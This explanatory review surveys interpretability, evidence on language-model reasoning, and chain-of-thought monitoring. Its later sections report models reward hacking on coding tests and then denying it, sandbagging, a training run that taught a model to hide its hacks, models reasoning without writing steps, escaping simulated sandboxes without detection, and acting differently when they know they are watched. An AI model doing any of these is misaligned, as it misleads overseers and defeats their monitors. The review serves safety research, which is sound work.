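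To measure how often autoencoders lead to discoveries, researchers would have to plant problems in many models and count how often auditors find them with and without an autoencoder. Until they do, a forecaster can accept that autoencoders sometimes reveal something new, but has no good estimate of how often they reveal something a simpler method would miss.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, returned to AxBench with a supervised method for choosing and labelling autoencoder features, and got close to LoRA's steering performance. This supports the complaint that poor labels had held autoencoders back. However, LoRA was well behind prompting in the original AxBench results, and relying on supervision gives up some of the autoencoder's main attraction.

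Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes autoencoders as a valuable but unwieldy tool for studying worrying transcripts, because even a short transcript can produce thousands of feature activations, many of them about syntax. Researchers there tried averaging the activity over a whole turn of conversation before training the autoencoder. In one example, a model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. Ordinary features mostly indicated digits and arithmetic, while the strongest averaged feature indicated wrong answers to number puzzles.

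In a larger comparison, a judge model preferred the averaged features as a description of a turn 77% of the time. However, they were less accurate for identifying the right turn out of ten, at 74% against 95%. Both methods use autoencoders, so the comparison can't show whether either is better than asking a language model to summarise the transcript.

The evidence still supports the claim that autoencoders can find directions with recognisable meanings and real effects. So far, it does not support the stronger claim that they are better than simple methods for working with known concepts. Nobody has shown that their features are a complete or correct list of what a model represents.

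### Google DeepMind's test tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team decided to give autoencoders lower priority after the harmful-intent results. In December 2025 it announced a broader decision to stop aiming for a complete account of how networks work and look for methods that help with particular safety problems. Nanda, who leads the team, had earlier told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the most ambitious vision of the field was probably dead.

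The team blamed its slow progress partly on its measurements. It had spent much of 2024 on autoencoders, judging them by the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. Lower reconstruction error was presumably better, but nobody knew how low it had to be, or what an autoencoder with a given error could do. The team said it learned little during the first six months about whether autoencoders would make models understandable.

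It now recommends that researchers check their progress on what it calls proxy tasks, which are measurable tests on today's models that stand in for goals nobody can test yet. For instance, to practice uncovering the aims of a future scheming model, researchers can train a hidden goal into a current model and ask colleagues who don't know the goal to find it. It advises trying prompting, probes and other simple methods first, and inventing something complicated only when those fail. Curiosity-driven projects are still welcome, but they should normally end in an objective test.

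The team's leading example comes from Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%, apparently because the model had become good at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activity, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoders did not produce a better one.

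That work is useful and the comparison with autoencoders is relevant, but it is one striking success, chosen to support a strategy. Google DeepMind reports that subtracting several other directions stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested without making it behave badly. The 8% figure therefore depends on which direction the researchers subtracted, and they have to rule out that the direction itself caused some of the bad behaviour.

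Test tasks can mislead in other ways. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", which could do very well on a benchmark but miss real deception. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not especially helpful while exploring. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance what their work would be good for.

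These objections are better advice for scientists than for forecasters. A researcher may have good reasons to follow an idea for years without testing it, but an outsider who wants to know whether the idea has produced a usable method still needs a test.

### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He first argues that researchers often can't tell from a model's behaviour which of several explanations is right, and that knowing the mechanism makes this much easier. Sonnet 4.5's perfect score is a fair example, because a well-behaved model and one that has spotted the test can give identical answers.

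Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, looked for interpretable circuits without relying on autoencoders. They trained new language models in which most weights are zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. For each of several simple tasks, they pruned away the parts of the model that were not needed for it. The remaining circuits often contained neurons for natural concepts, with a small number of connections that a person could follow.

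Google DeepMind sees no sign that models designed to be readable will become cheap enough to compete with the most capable ones. The circuits themselves are also in some doubt. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reproduces the basic results on new tasks, but gives evidence that the pruning step can "find" circuits that were not really in the original model.

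## Reasoning in language models: striking successes and striking failures

Researchers who study whether language models can reason can usually check the models' answers, an advantage over those who study the models' internal workings. They have still often argued from examples. From 2022 onwards, optimists published problems that models had surprisingly solved, and sceptics published slightly altered problems that the same models got wrong.

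### Unicorns, popcorn and letter strings

The first big success was chain-of-thought prompting, which Jason Wei and colleagues at Google introduced in 2022. It puts a few worked solutions in the prompt so that the model writes out its own steps before answering. In their best-known example, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when asked directly and 9 when it wrote out the steps. The technique also raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, from 17.9% to 56.9%. That gain is real even if the written steps don't reflect how the model reached its answers.

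Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft relied much more on examples in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023). An early version of GPT-4 drew a unicorn in code, proved in rhyme that there are infinitely many primes, and worked out how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. They suggested that one could reasonably see GPT-4 as an early, incomplete form of general intelligence, but admitted that their approach was subjective and informal. In one of their few quantitative tests, GPT-4 got only 58% of sums like 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 right when it had to answer at once, though it did far better when it wrote out the steps.

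Also in early 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski tested whether models could track what other people believe, an ability known as theory of mind. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and cannot see inside. A version of GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that Sam would expect chocolate. It solved 93% of Kosinski's tasks, about as many as a nine-year-old. Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that GPT-3 matched or beat university students on several kinds of analogy, including puzzles such as "if abcd becomes abce, what does ijkl become?"

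Kosinski and Webb's group each ran systematic evaluations, but they used types of problem that had been in textbooks and papers for decades, so a model could score well by recognising the type.

### The same problems with one thing changed

Tomer Ullman tested this by making the bag transparent. Sam could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still predicted that Sam would expect chocolate. Ullman showed only a handful of altered stories. He argued that odd failures should count for more than a high average score when someone claims a machine has theory of mind.

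A few failures refute the idea that GPT-3.5 tracks beliefs in general, but they don't show how often it gets such stories right. Kosinski measured this in a later version of the study by building the alterations into the test. Each of 40 tasks came with matched control stories, and a model had to get all eight versions of a task right. The model that had scored 93% on the earlier version scored 20% on this one. GPT-4 scored 75%, about level with six-year-olds.

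Kosinski's first claim was badly wrong about the model it described, but a much weaker version was roughly right about the next model.

Zhaofeng Wu, Linlu Qiu and colleagues altered tasks more methodically. They kept the reasoning the same but changed a convention, for example by asking for sums in base 9, where 27 + 62 is 100. Across eleven tasks, models usually did better than chance on the unfamiliar version but clearly worse than on the familiar one. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell similarly altered Webb's letter puzzles by shuffling the alphabet. People still did well, but the GPT models got worse.

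Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which language models were bad at for reasons unrelated to analogy. When they let GPT-4 write and run code to do the counting, it solved the puzzles. This supports the claim that the model could form the analogy, but anyone using GPT-4 without code would still have had to plan for the errors.

### 1,205 fresh problems

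By 2024 the best models answered more than nine in ten GSM8K problems correctly. The problems had been public since 2021, so some of the answers might have come from memory. To check this, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) paid people to write 1,205 new problems of the same kind, called GSM1k, for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They matched GSM8K in the number of steps and the size of the answers, and kept the new problems private.

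The new problems were a good match for the old ones. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, they solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new set may be slightly easier.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 |
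| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 |

Both camps were partly right. Several families of smaller models had inflated scores at nearly every size, while the leading models did about as well on the new problems as on the old. Even the models with the largest drops could solve many problems they had never seen. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, scored about six points lower on the new problems but still solved just over half of them.

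Memorisation seems to be only part of the explanation. Models that assigned higher probability to the original GSM8K text tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was just 0.36. Zhang and colleagues suspect that some developers also trained on similar problems or picked the version of their model that scored best on GSM8K.

The figures for individual models are less reliable than the overall pattern. With a different prompt, Llama's drop shrank from 6.2 points to 2.3, and the drop for one version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro grew from 0.5 to 3.5. A forecaster could safely have taken a few points off a small model's score, but would have had no basis for concluding that models were merely reciting.

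### Small kiwis

Five months later, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) published the best-known counter-demonstration, *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 variants of each with new names and numbers. They tested 25 models, reported that accuracy fell consistently, and concluded that the models were not really reasoning.

"GSM-Symbolic" also added irrelevant remarks to math problems. In a widely shared example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis. Such remarks cut accuracy by up to 65%, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%.

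Later researchers have re-tested both results. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the first experiment on 20 of the models, all with public weights. They used a statistical model that allows for some questions being harder than others, and found a statistically significant change in only eight of the models. For five of those eight, the effect was not significant under any of the four other prompt formats they tried.

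Długosz and colleagues also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the original questions, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said otherwise. Larger numbers make arithmetic harder for every model, which may partly explain why the drop looked so consistent. The 25 models all took the same slightly harder test, so their results are not 25 independent pieces of evidence. Długosz and colleagues have not shown that the effect is zero, because with only 100 original questions, a real drop of a few points could easily miss statistical significance.

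*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* describes a March 2026 re-run of the irrelevant-remark test. Mirzadeh and colleagues never released the original dataset, so the re-run used 945 new remarks written by Claude Opus 4.6. At first, accuracy dropped about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then judged that only 117 of the remarks were truly irrelevant. One of the others, that three baskets in a basketball game were "later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers", might well change the score. On the questions with truly irrelevant remarks, accuracy fell by between 0 and 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no change.

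The re-run had only 117 questions, so it could have missed a drop of a few points, though it is unlikely to have missed one of thirty points. The auditor may also have kept only the remarks that language models easily ignore, but when a second auditor kept 36% of the remarks instead of 12%, the drops were still indistinguishable from zero.

The post concludes that the 2024 findings were valid at the time but no longer describe the best models. But one of the three models in the re-run was the version of GPT-4o that was current when Mirzadeh and colleagues published, and it also coped once the ambiguous remarks were removed. Because that model had not improved in the meantime, much of its well-known failure probably came from the questions.

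### The Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025, several of the same Apple researchers tested reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave these models four puzzles that can be made harder step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving N disks takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 and ten need 1,023.

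This was a systematic evaluation, with 25 attempts per puzzle size and a program that checked every move. In all four puzzles, accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. Near that point, the models began to write less reasoning, though they had not reached their length limit. Giving them the algorithm did not help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

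Critics pointed out that some of the largest puzzles were impossible to pass. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argues that a full list of moves would not fit in the permitted output. The first version contained an arithmetic error, and the corrected estimate is 10 tokens per move. The limit was 64,000 tokens, and at that rate 12 disks need about 41,000 and 13 need about 82,000. In another puzzle, the solver must ferry pairs of actors and agents across a river without leaving any actor with someone else's agent. This puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three.

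Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the towers with more than 12 disks and the river crossings with six or more pairs. They point out in their defence that the models had already failed on much smaller puzzles. Reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, too early for the output limit to explain.

Small slips might explain a good deal of it. Suppose a model gets each move right with the same probability, whatever came before. Its chance of completing the whole tower is then that probability multiplied by itself once per move:

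| Disks | Moves | 99% of moves right | 99.9% of moves right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

In the third column, accuracy collapses between five and eight disks even though there is no barrier at any size. A model that makes a tenth as many slips gets much further. Such slips would also explain why the algorithm didn't help, since the models probably knew it already and were failing to carry it out.

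Shojaee and colleagues reject a version of this explanation because DeepSeek-R1's accuracy still collapsed after they removed the randomness from its choice of words, but a model without randomness can still make mistakes. Their better evidence is that the error rate varies. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed within 50 with twelve, and it made only about four correct moves in the river crossing puzzle.

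*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 re-test, casts doubt on puzzle size as a measure of difficulty. It covered only solvable river-crossing puzzles, with up to 100 pairs. The model struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat that held three, but had little trouble with 100 pairs when the boat held four. A graph of accuracy against the number of pairs could therefore show a collapse or a recovery, depending on which boat sizes the researchers chose.

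### Mathematics in 2026

Seventeen months after *The Illusion of Thinking*, a mathematician and a language model proved the Riemann hypothesis.

The Riemann Hypothesis, which Riemann proposed in 1859, says that certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line. This would tightly limit how far the count of primes can stray from a simple estimate. There were many failed attempts to prove it that could be quoted. In May 2026, *200 AI attempts at the Riemann Hypothesis. Zero proofs. Surprisingly interesting* (x2ever, 2026) reported on six months of attempts by an AI agent. If those attempts had been independent, 200 failures would put that agent's success rate below about 1.5% per attempt, but they could not put any limit on the success rate of a better model.

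In August an unreleased version of Claude also failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, though Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that the model raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* fairly described the hypothesis as "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago", though that description would have been a poor forecast.

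Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), it consists of about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, and two Lean organisations endorsed it the next day. No readable version exists. According to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026), Alpöge's attempt at one ran to more than 250,000 pages.

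A checked proof shows that the theorem is true, but not how much of the work the model did. Alpöge describes guiding the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, so this success shows what an expert and a model can do together. Other results needed less help. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* lists the disproof among AI's autonomous contributions and calls such results an "existence proof".

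*The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, describes how OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October. The hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, always needs exponential time. Anthropic posted its own refutation and wrote that Claude had found the core algorithm with no human input.

Each of these successes shows that a model can produce such a result. Estimating how often models succeed also requires data on failures, which companies have published unevenly. When OpenAI announced solutions to ten old problems in August, at less than $2,000 each, Willison (2026) noted that the company had not disclosed how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

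Other releases included the number of problems tried. Mathematicians had run Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems by May 2025. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that it slightly improved on the best known result in 23 cases, equalled it in 36 and fell short in 8. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given a model. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), 63% of the 372 were fully solved, or about 6% of all the problems tried. Including partial results, the rate was 9%, well below the 45% for an earlier OpenAI announcement. The rate evidently depends heavily on which problems are included.

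A list that the companies did not choose is therefore especially useful. METR's *Q* (2026), a note on how far AI has sped up discovery, suggests counting solutions to problems from existing lists, such as Hilbert's. In December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Thirty-two of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a whole year was four.

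Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of what people had achieved over the past decade, which is evidence against the common objection that AI is mainly good at stumbling on counterexamples. But 32% is not the chance that a model will solve the next problem it is given, because the most famous problems attract the most effort and some of the 32 results needed substantial help from people.

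### How a rare success becomes a common one

These results make *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* look better than it did in 2023. GPT-4 could not reliably do short sums without writing out the steps, so the title overstated that model's abilities. But the title was a better guess about where the technology was heading than most of the criticism was. Wei's technique has held up even better, because developers began to train models to write long chains of thought.

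One reason for the pattern is that once developers have seen a model succeed, they can make that success more frequent. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts and a program can recognise a correct solution, 300 independent attempts will produce at least one about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Developers can also train the model on the successful attempts so that it needs fewer tries next time.

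Shojaee and colleagues' own data contain some evidence of this. They let ordinary models and reasoning models generate the same total amount of text on the competition problems in MATH-500, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The ordinary models did about as well. They could already find the answers sometimes, so on these problems the extra training mainly made success more frequent. The reasoning models kept a lead on newer competition problems, which suggests that they had also gained new abilities, though Shojaee and colleagues note that familiarity with the older problems might explain why the results differed between the two sets.

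The famous cases are a biased sample, since few people remember a striking demonstration that led nowhere. Forecasts written down in advance are a fairer test. In January 2026 the blog Planned Obsolescence listed ten tasks in five areas and gave either an 80% or a 20% chance that AI would do each by the end of the year. Planned Obsolescence (2026) scored these forecasts in August. Progress in mathematics was much faster than forecast. Leading systems had all failed the hardest problem at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and a year later several had perfect scores. Progress in games was slightly faster than forecast, video and logistics were roughly on track, and no AI had come close to organising a wedding for 100 guests.

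Forecasters should expect a rare success to become common fastest where somebody can easily check the results and try again. This is possible with mathematical proofs, which a program can check all night. It is much harder with wedding planning, because a couple cannot hold 300 weddings to find the best plan.

### Discounting a failure

Ullman's stories, the base-9 sums and the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi all showed real mistakes. People went wrong when they read these results as limits on what language models could ever do. Like a guarantee, a claim about such limits covers every later model and every way of prompting the present one, so no number of failures can prove it.

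Forecasters should discount a selected failure as much as a selected success, but they should first check that the question has a fair answer. Reading the questions would have cast doubt on many of the irrelevant remarks, and working out the river crossings by hand would have exposed the impossible ones.

Zhang and colleagues' finding about small models needs much less discounting. They set out to write problems that matched GSM8K, gave all 1,205 to every model, and published the good scores as well as the bad ones. Their result was also the least dramatic of the sceptical ones, at eight percentage points or less.

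Ullman's rule that failures should outweigh averages still applies when someone relies on a model never to make a certain mistake. If a model screens requests for help with weapons, one altered story that gets past it is a serious problem even if it handles thousands of others correctly. The developer should fix that failure and look for more, but should not conclude that the next model will fail on the same story.

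## Written reasoning as a way to monitor a model

Writing out their reasoning step by step made language models better at mathematics, and it also gave safety researchers a way to monitor them. A model that works out in plain English how to do a task may also work out in plain English how to cheat at it, and a monitor reading those steps could stop it. This is called chain-of-thought monitoring. The monitor can be a person but is usually another model, because AI agents write far more than people could check. It reads the reasoning, often alongside a record of the agent's actions, and can block an action or call in a human.

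*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several other organisations, called monitoring a model's written reasoning a unique opportunity for AI safety. It also acknowledged that monitors would miss some misbehaviour and warned that the opportunity might be fragile.

### Cheating in plain English

In 2025, researchers published transcripts in which models wrote explicit plans to make a coding test pass without solving the problem. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models from several developers that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the task's creator did not intend. The models showed that they knew users did not want this, and disavowed cheating when asked about it.

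A written plan to cheat is hard to explain innocently, so one transcript proves that a model sometimes cheats and reveals it. It does not show how often the model cheats without revealing it. Suppose researchers find 100 cheats by searching the reasoning for incriminating sentences. The reasoning will reveal all 100, whether the model cheated 100 times or 1,000 times. To estimate what share of all cheating the reasoning reveals, the researchers have to find cheats another way, such as by inspecting the finished code, and then check the reasoning behind each one.

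Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI measured their monitors' performance in 2025 and found that they reliably caught reward hacking on coding tasks. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) compare this result with a study in which monitors had mixed success at catching sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test.

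Any such count also depends on how well researchers can recognise cheating. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) revised its cheating monitor several times and tested it on examples people had identified by hand. AISI still describes the resulting counts as lower bounds.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

A chain of thought is faithful if it accurately describes what produced the model's answer. Monitorability is a more practical property, which AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular system.

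Suppose a model writes that it will delete a failing test because the test is out of date, when it actually chose to do so to get a higher score. The reasoning is unfaithful, but a monitor can still use it to predict the deletion. A chain of thought may also be entirely accurate yet leave out the one fact the monitor needed.

Researchers usually measure faithfulness by planting a hint. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a remark such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". If the model switches to A, they check whether its reasoning mentions the professor:

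faithfulness = (switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint) ÷ (all answers that switched to the hinted option)

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. In some tests, they arranged the answers to the worked examples in a pattern, and in others they attributed an answer to an authority. *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, an essay critical of how people use such results, reports that the planted feature changed the models' answers but the reasoning did not mention it.

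In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Hints that influenced Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers appeared in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and for DeepSeek-R1 the figure was 39%. In the test closest to a real safety problem, where training rewarded models for exploiting hints, their reasoning included the exploit less than 2% of the time.

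*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) shows that models differ widely in how often their reasoning mentions a hint that changed their answer. Readers often took these well-known figures as a verdict on chains of thought in general, which was premature. Young gave 12 open models 498 questions, each once without a hint and once with each of Chen's six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the rate at which the reasoning mentioned the hint in these cases ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

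How often a model mentions a hint depends as much on the type of hint as on the model. Young describes a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A reader could therefore quote 39%, 94.6% or under 2% as the rate at which DeepSeek-R1 mentions hints.

The results also depend on how cases are scored. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases using three methods, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that appealed to a user's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* criticizes the choice of cases in earlier research. Models kept their correct answer despite a misleading hint in 67% to 76% of instances. Earlier researchers had automatically counted these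 instances as faithful, but many models failed to mention the hint in them too.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Some omission is unavoidable, since a complete account of every influence would amount to a transcript of the whole computation. Hint tests do show that a monitor cannot rely on the reasoning to reveal every influence on an answer. They show much less about misconduct that takes planning, because a model can copy an answer from a professor without planning.

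### When a model has to write things down

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, an August 2025 reply to the hint experiments, suggests treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad, which a model uses for work it cannot easily do without writing it out. A scratchpad can show what a model is working on even if it is not a faithful account of the model's reasoning.

To test this, METR gave models clues, some of them complicated, to questions they could not otherwise answer. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the reasoning almost always contained enough information for a monitor to tell that it had used the clue. Scott Emmons and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025 from experiments in which monitoring was perfect or nearly perfect. They argued that monitoring had failed in earlier work on tasks where the model already had its answer and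 the reasoning merely rationalised it.

The best argument for chain-of-thought monitoring was that a model would presumably need to reason in writing to carry out complicated sabotage. Bürger and colleagues have since found a gap in this argument. A model may need written reasoning to reach its answer, but not for what the monitor is looking for. For example, a model diagnosing a patient might have to convert laboratory values into familiar units step by step, but could take the patient's age into account in a single step, without writing about it.

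To measure such an influence, they compared how often a model gave the right diagnosis when the patient's record included some attribute, such as sex, and when it did not. If these rates are p₁ and p₀, the attribute must have influenced at least a share R of the correct answers:

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

The monitorability score is the share of correct answers whose reasoning mentions the attribute's influence, divided by R, with a maximum of 1. If a model is right 50% of the time with the attribute and 40% without it, R is 20%. If the reasoning mentions the influence in only 2% of correct answers, the score is 0.1, so the reasoning omitted the influence in at least nine-tenths of the cases in which the attribute mattered.

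Bürger and colleagues counted written reasoning as necessary only where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right answer without it. This threshold rules out rationalisation. On a hard diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that met the threshold, and another clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never mentioned either influence.

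Their title claims only that monitoring *can* fail even when the reasoning is necessary, and the experiment supports that. The rates come from four open models in two families, on harmless tasks that the researchers chose partly because individual attributes had large effects. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work if a behaviour takes many consecutive reasoning steps, so METR's finding still seems a reasonable guide to elaborate plots. It is a poor guide to a slight bias, such as an AI code reviewer being lenient with work by a copy of itself, which might do great harm without requiring a plan.

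### Scoring a monitor

OpenAI's researchers built a larger set of monitorability tests, which measure whether a monitor can work out what a model did, which steps it took or what influenced its answer. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the data, along with the code for the main measure, in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) explains that this measure multiplies the monitor's sensitivity (the share of real cases it catches) by its specificity (the share of innocent cases it does not flag).

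| Imaginary monitor | Sensitivity | Specificity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Flags only blatant cases | 40% | 99% | 0.40 |
| Catches most cases with some false alarms | 90% | 90% | 0.81 |

Because of the multiplication, a monitor can't score well by flagging everything. But the score doesn't reflect how rare misconduct is. If one task in a thousand involves misconduct, the monitor in the last row raises about 111 false alarms for every case it catches. A developer with few human reviewers might prefer the monitor that scores 0.40.

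A subtler problem arises when researchers keep only the prompts on which a hint or other intervention changed the model's behaviour. On some of these prompts, the behaviour will have changed by chance. If the researchers then score the same responses they used for filtering, they overestimate the intervention's influence and fault the written reasoning for not mentioning it. Hand-picked examples create the same problem, but here it occurs within a systematic evaluation. Guan and colleagues' code includes a correction. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a new language model, gives an example in which its developers sampled 30 responses with each intervention and 30 without, and used different responses for filtering and scoring.

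The Beam developers also compared models at similar output lengths, since a model that writes more tends to be easier to monitor. Without this control, a developer could seem to have made a model easier to monitor just by making it wordier. Beam matched GLM-5.3-Flash, a rival of similar size, at revealing the steps it had taken. Both models scored low on a test of conformity.

### A training run that taught silence

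In the most informative failure of 2026, which came with a control, Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the account in the Gemini 4 Argon safety report, which describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. The use of words related to hacking fell by 61%, while features of the solutions associated with hacking rose by 26%. The share of reward hacks that happened without any mention in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

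A rough calculation shows how much this would mislead someone who reads only the reasoning. Suppose there are 1,000 hacks at the start, 888 visible in the reasoning and 112 silent. If hacking rose by 26%, as the features associated with it did, there would be 1,260 hacks at the end, about 801 visible and 459 silent. The reader would see hacking fall by about a tenth, when it had actually risen by about a quarter and silent hacking had roughly quadrupled.

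In a comparable run where the process that set the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty taught the model not to mention it. The exact figures come from one small run, so they are weak evidence of the rate in any released model. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the episode to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

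Avoiding such penalties may not be enough. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments on open models. When researchers added a common term that keeps a model close to its earlier behaviour to the training objective, the model learned to cheat while its reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem.

### Harder problems without written steps

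A model can also become harder to monitor by getting better. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, studied two abilities that could weaken monitoring: solving problems without writing any reasoning, and controlling what the reasoning contains. Models that were better at predicting text after pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, could do more without written steps. Some changes to the models' design had the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over its reasoning.

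Wang and colleagues call these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, which is fair because a model that could reason without writing might still write its reasoning down. They still expect monitoring to become harder as models improve. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link with pretraining and urges other developers to publish their figures.

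*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports that when AISI tested frontier models before release, many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the main figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes.

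AISI also told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but struggled to keep it up when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The test did not measure how often models leave out such content without being told to.

AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, against less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% is the most quotable figure, but it excludes the 64% of episodes in which the model refused to try. Across all episodes, it escaped undetected in about 16%. AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught almost every escape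 that required the most complicated actions. The 45% also doesn't measure chain-of-thought monitoring, because the monitor never saw the reasoning.

Some models may behave differently because they know they are being monitored. In 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored. A monitor's detection rate in a test may therefore not hold in ordinary use, even for the same model.

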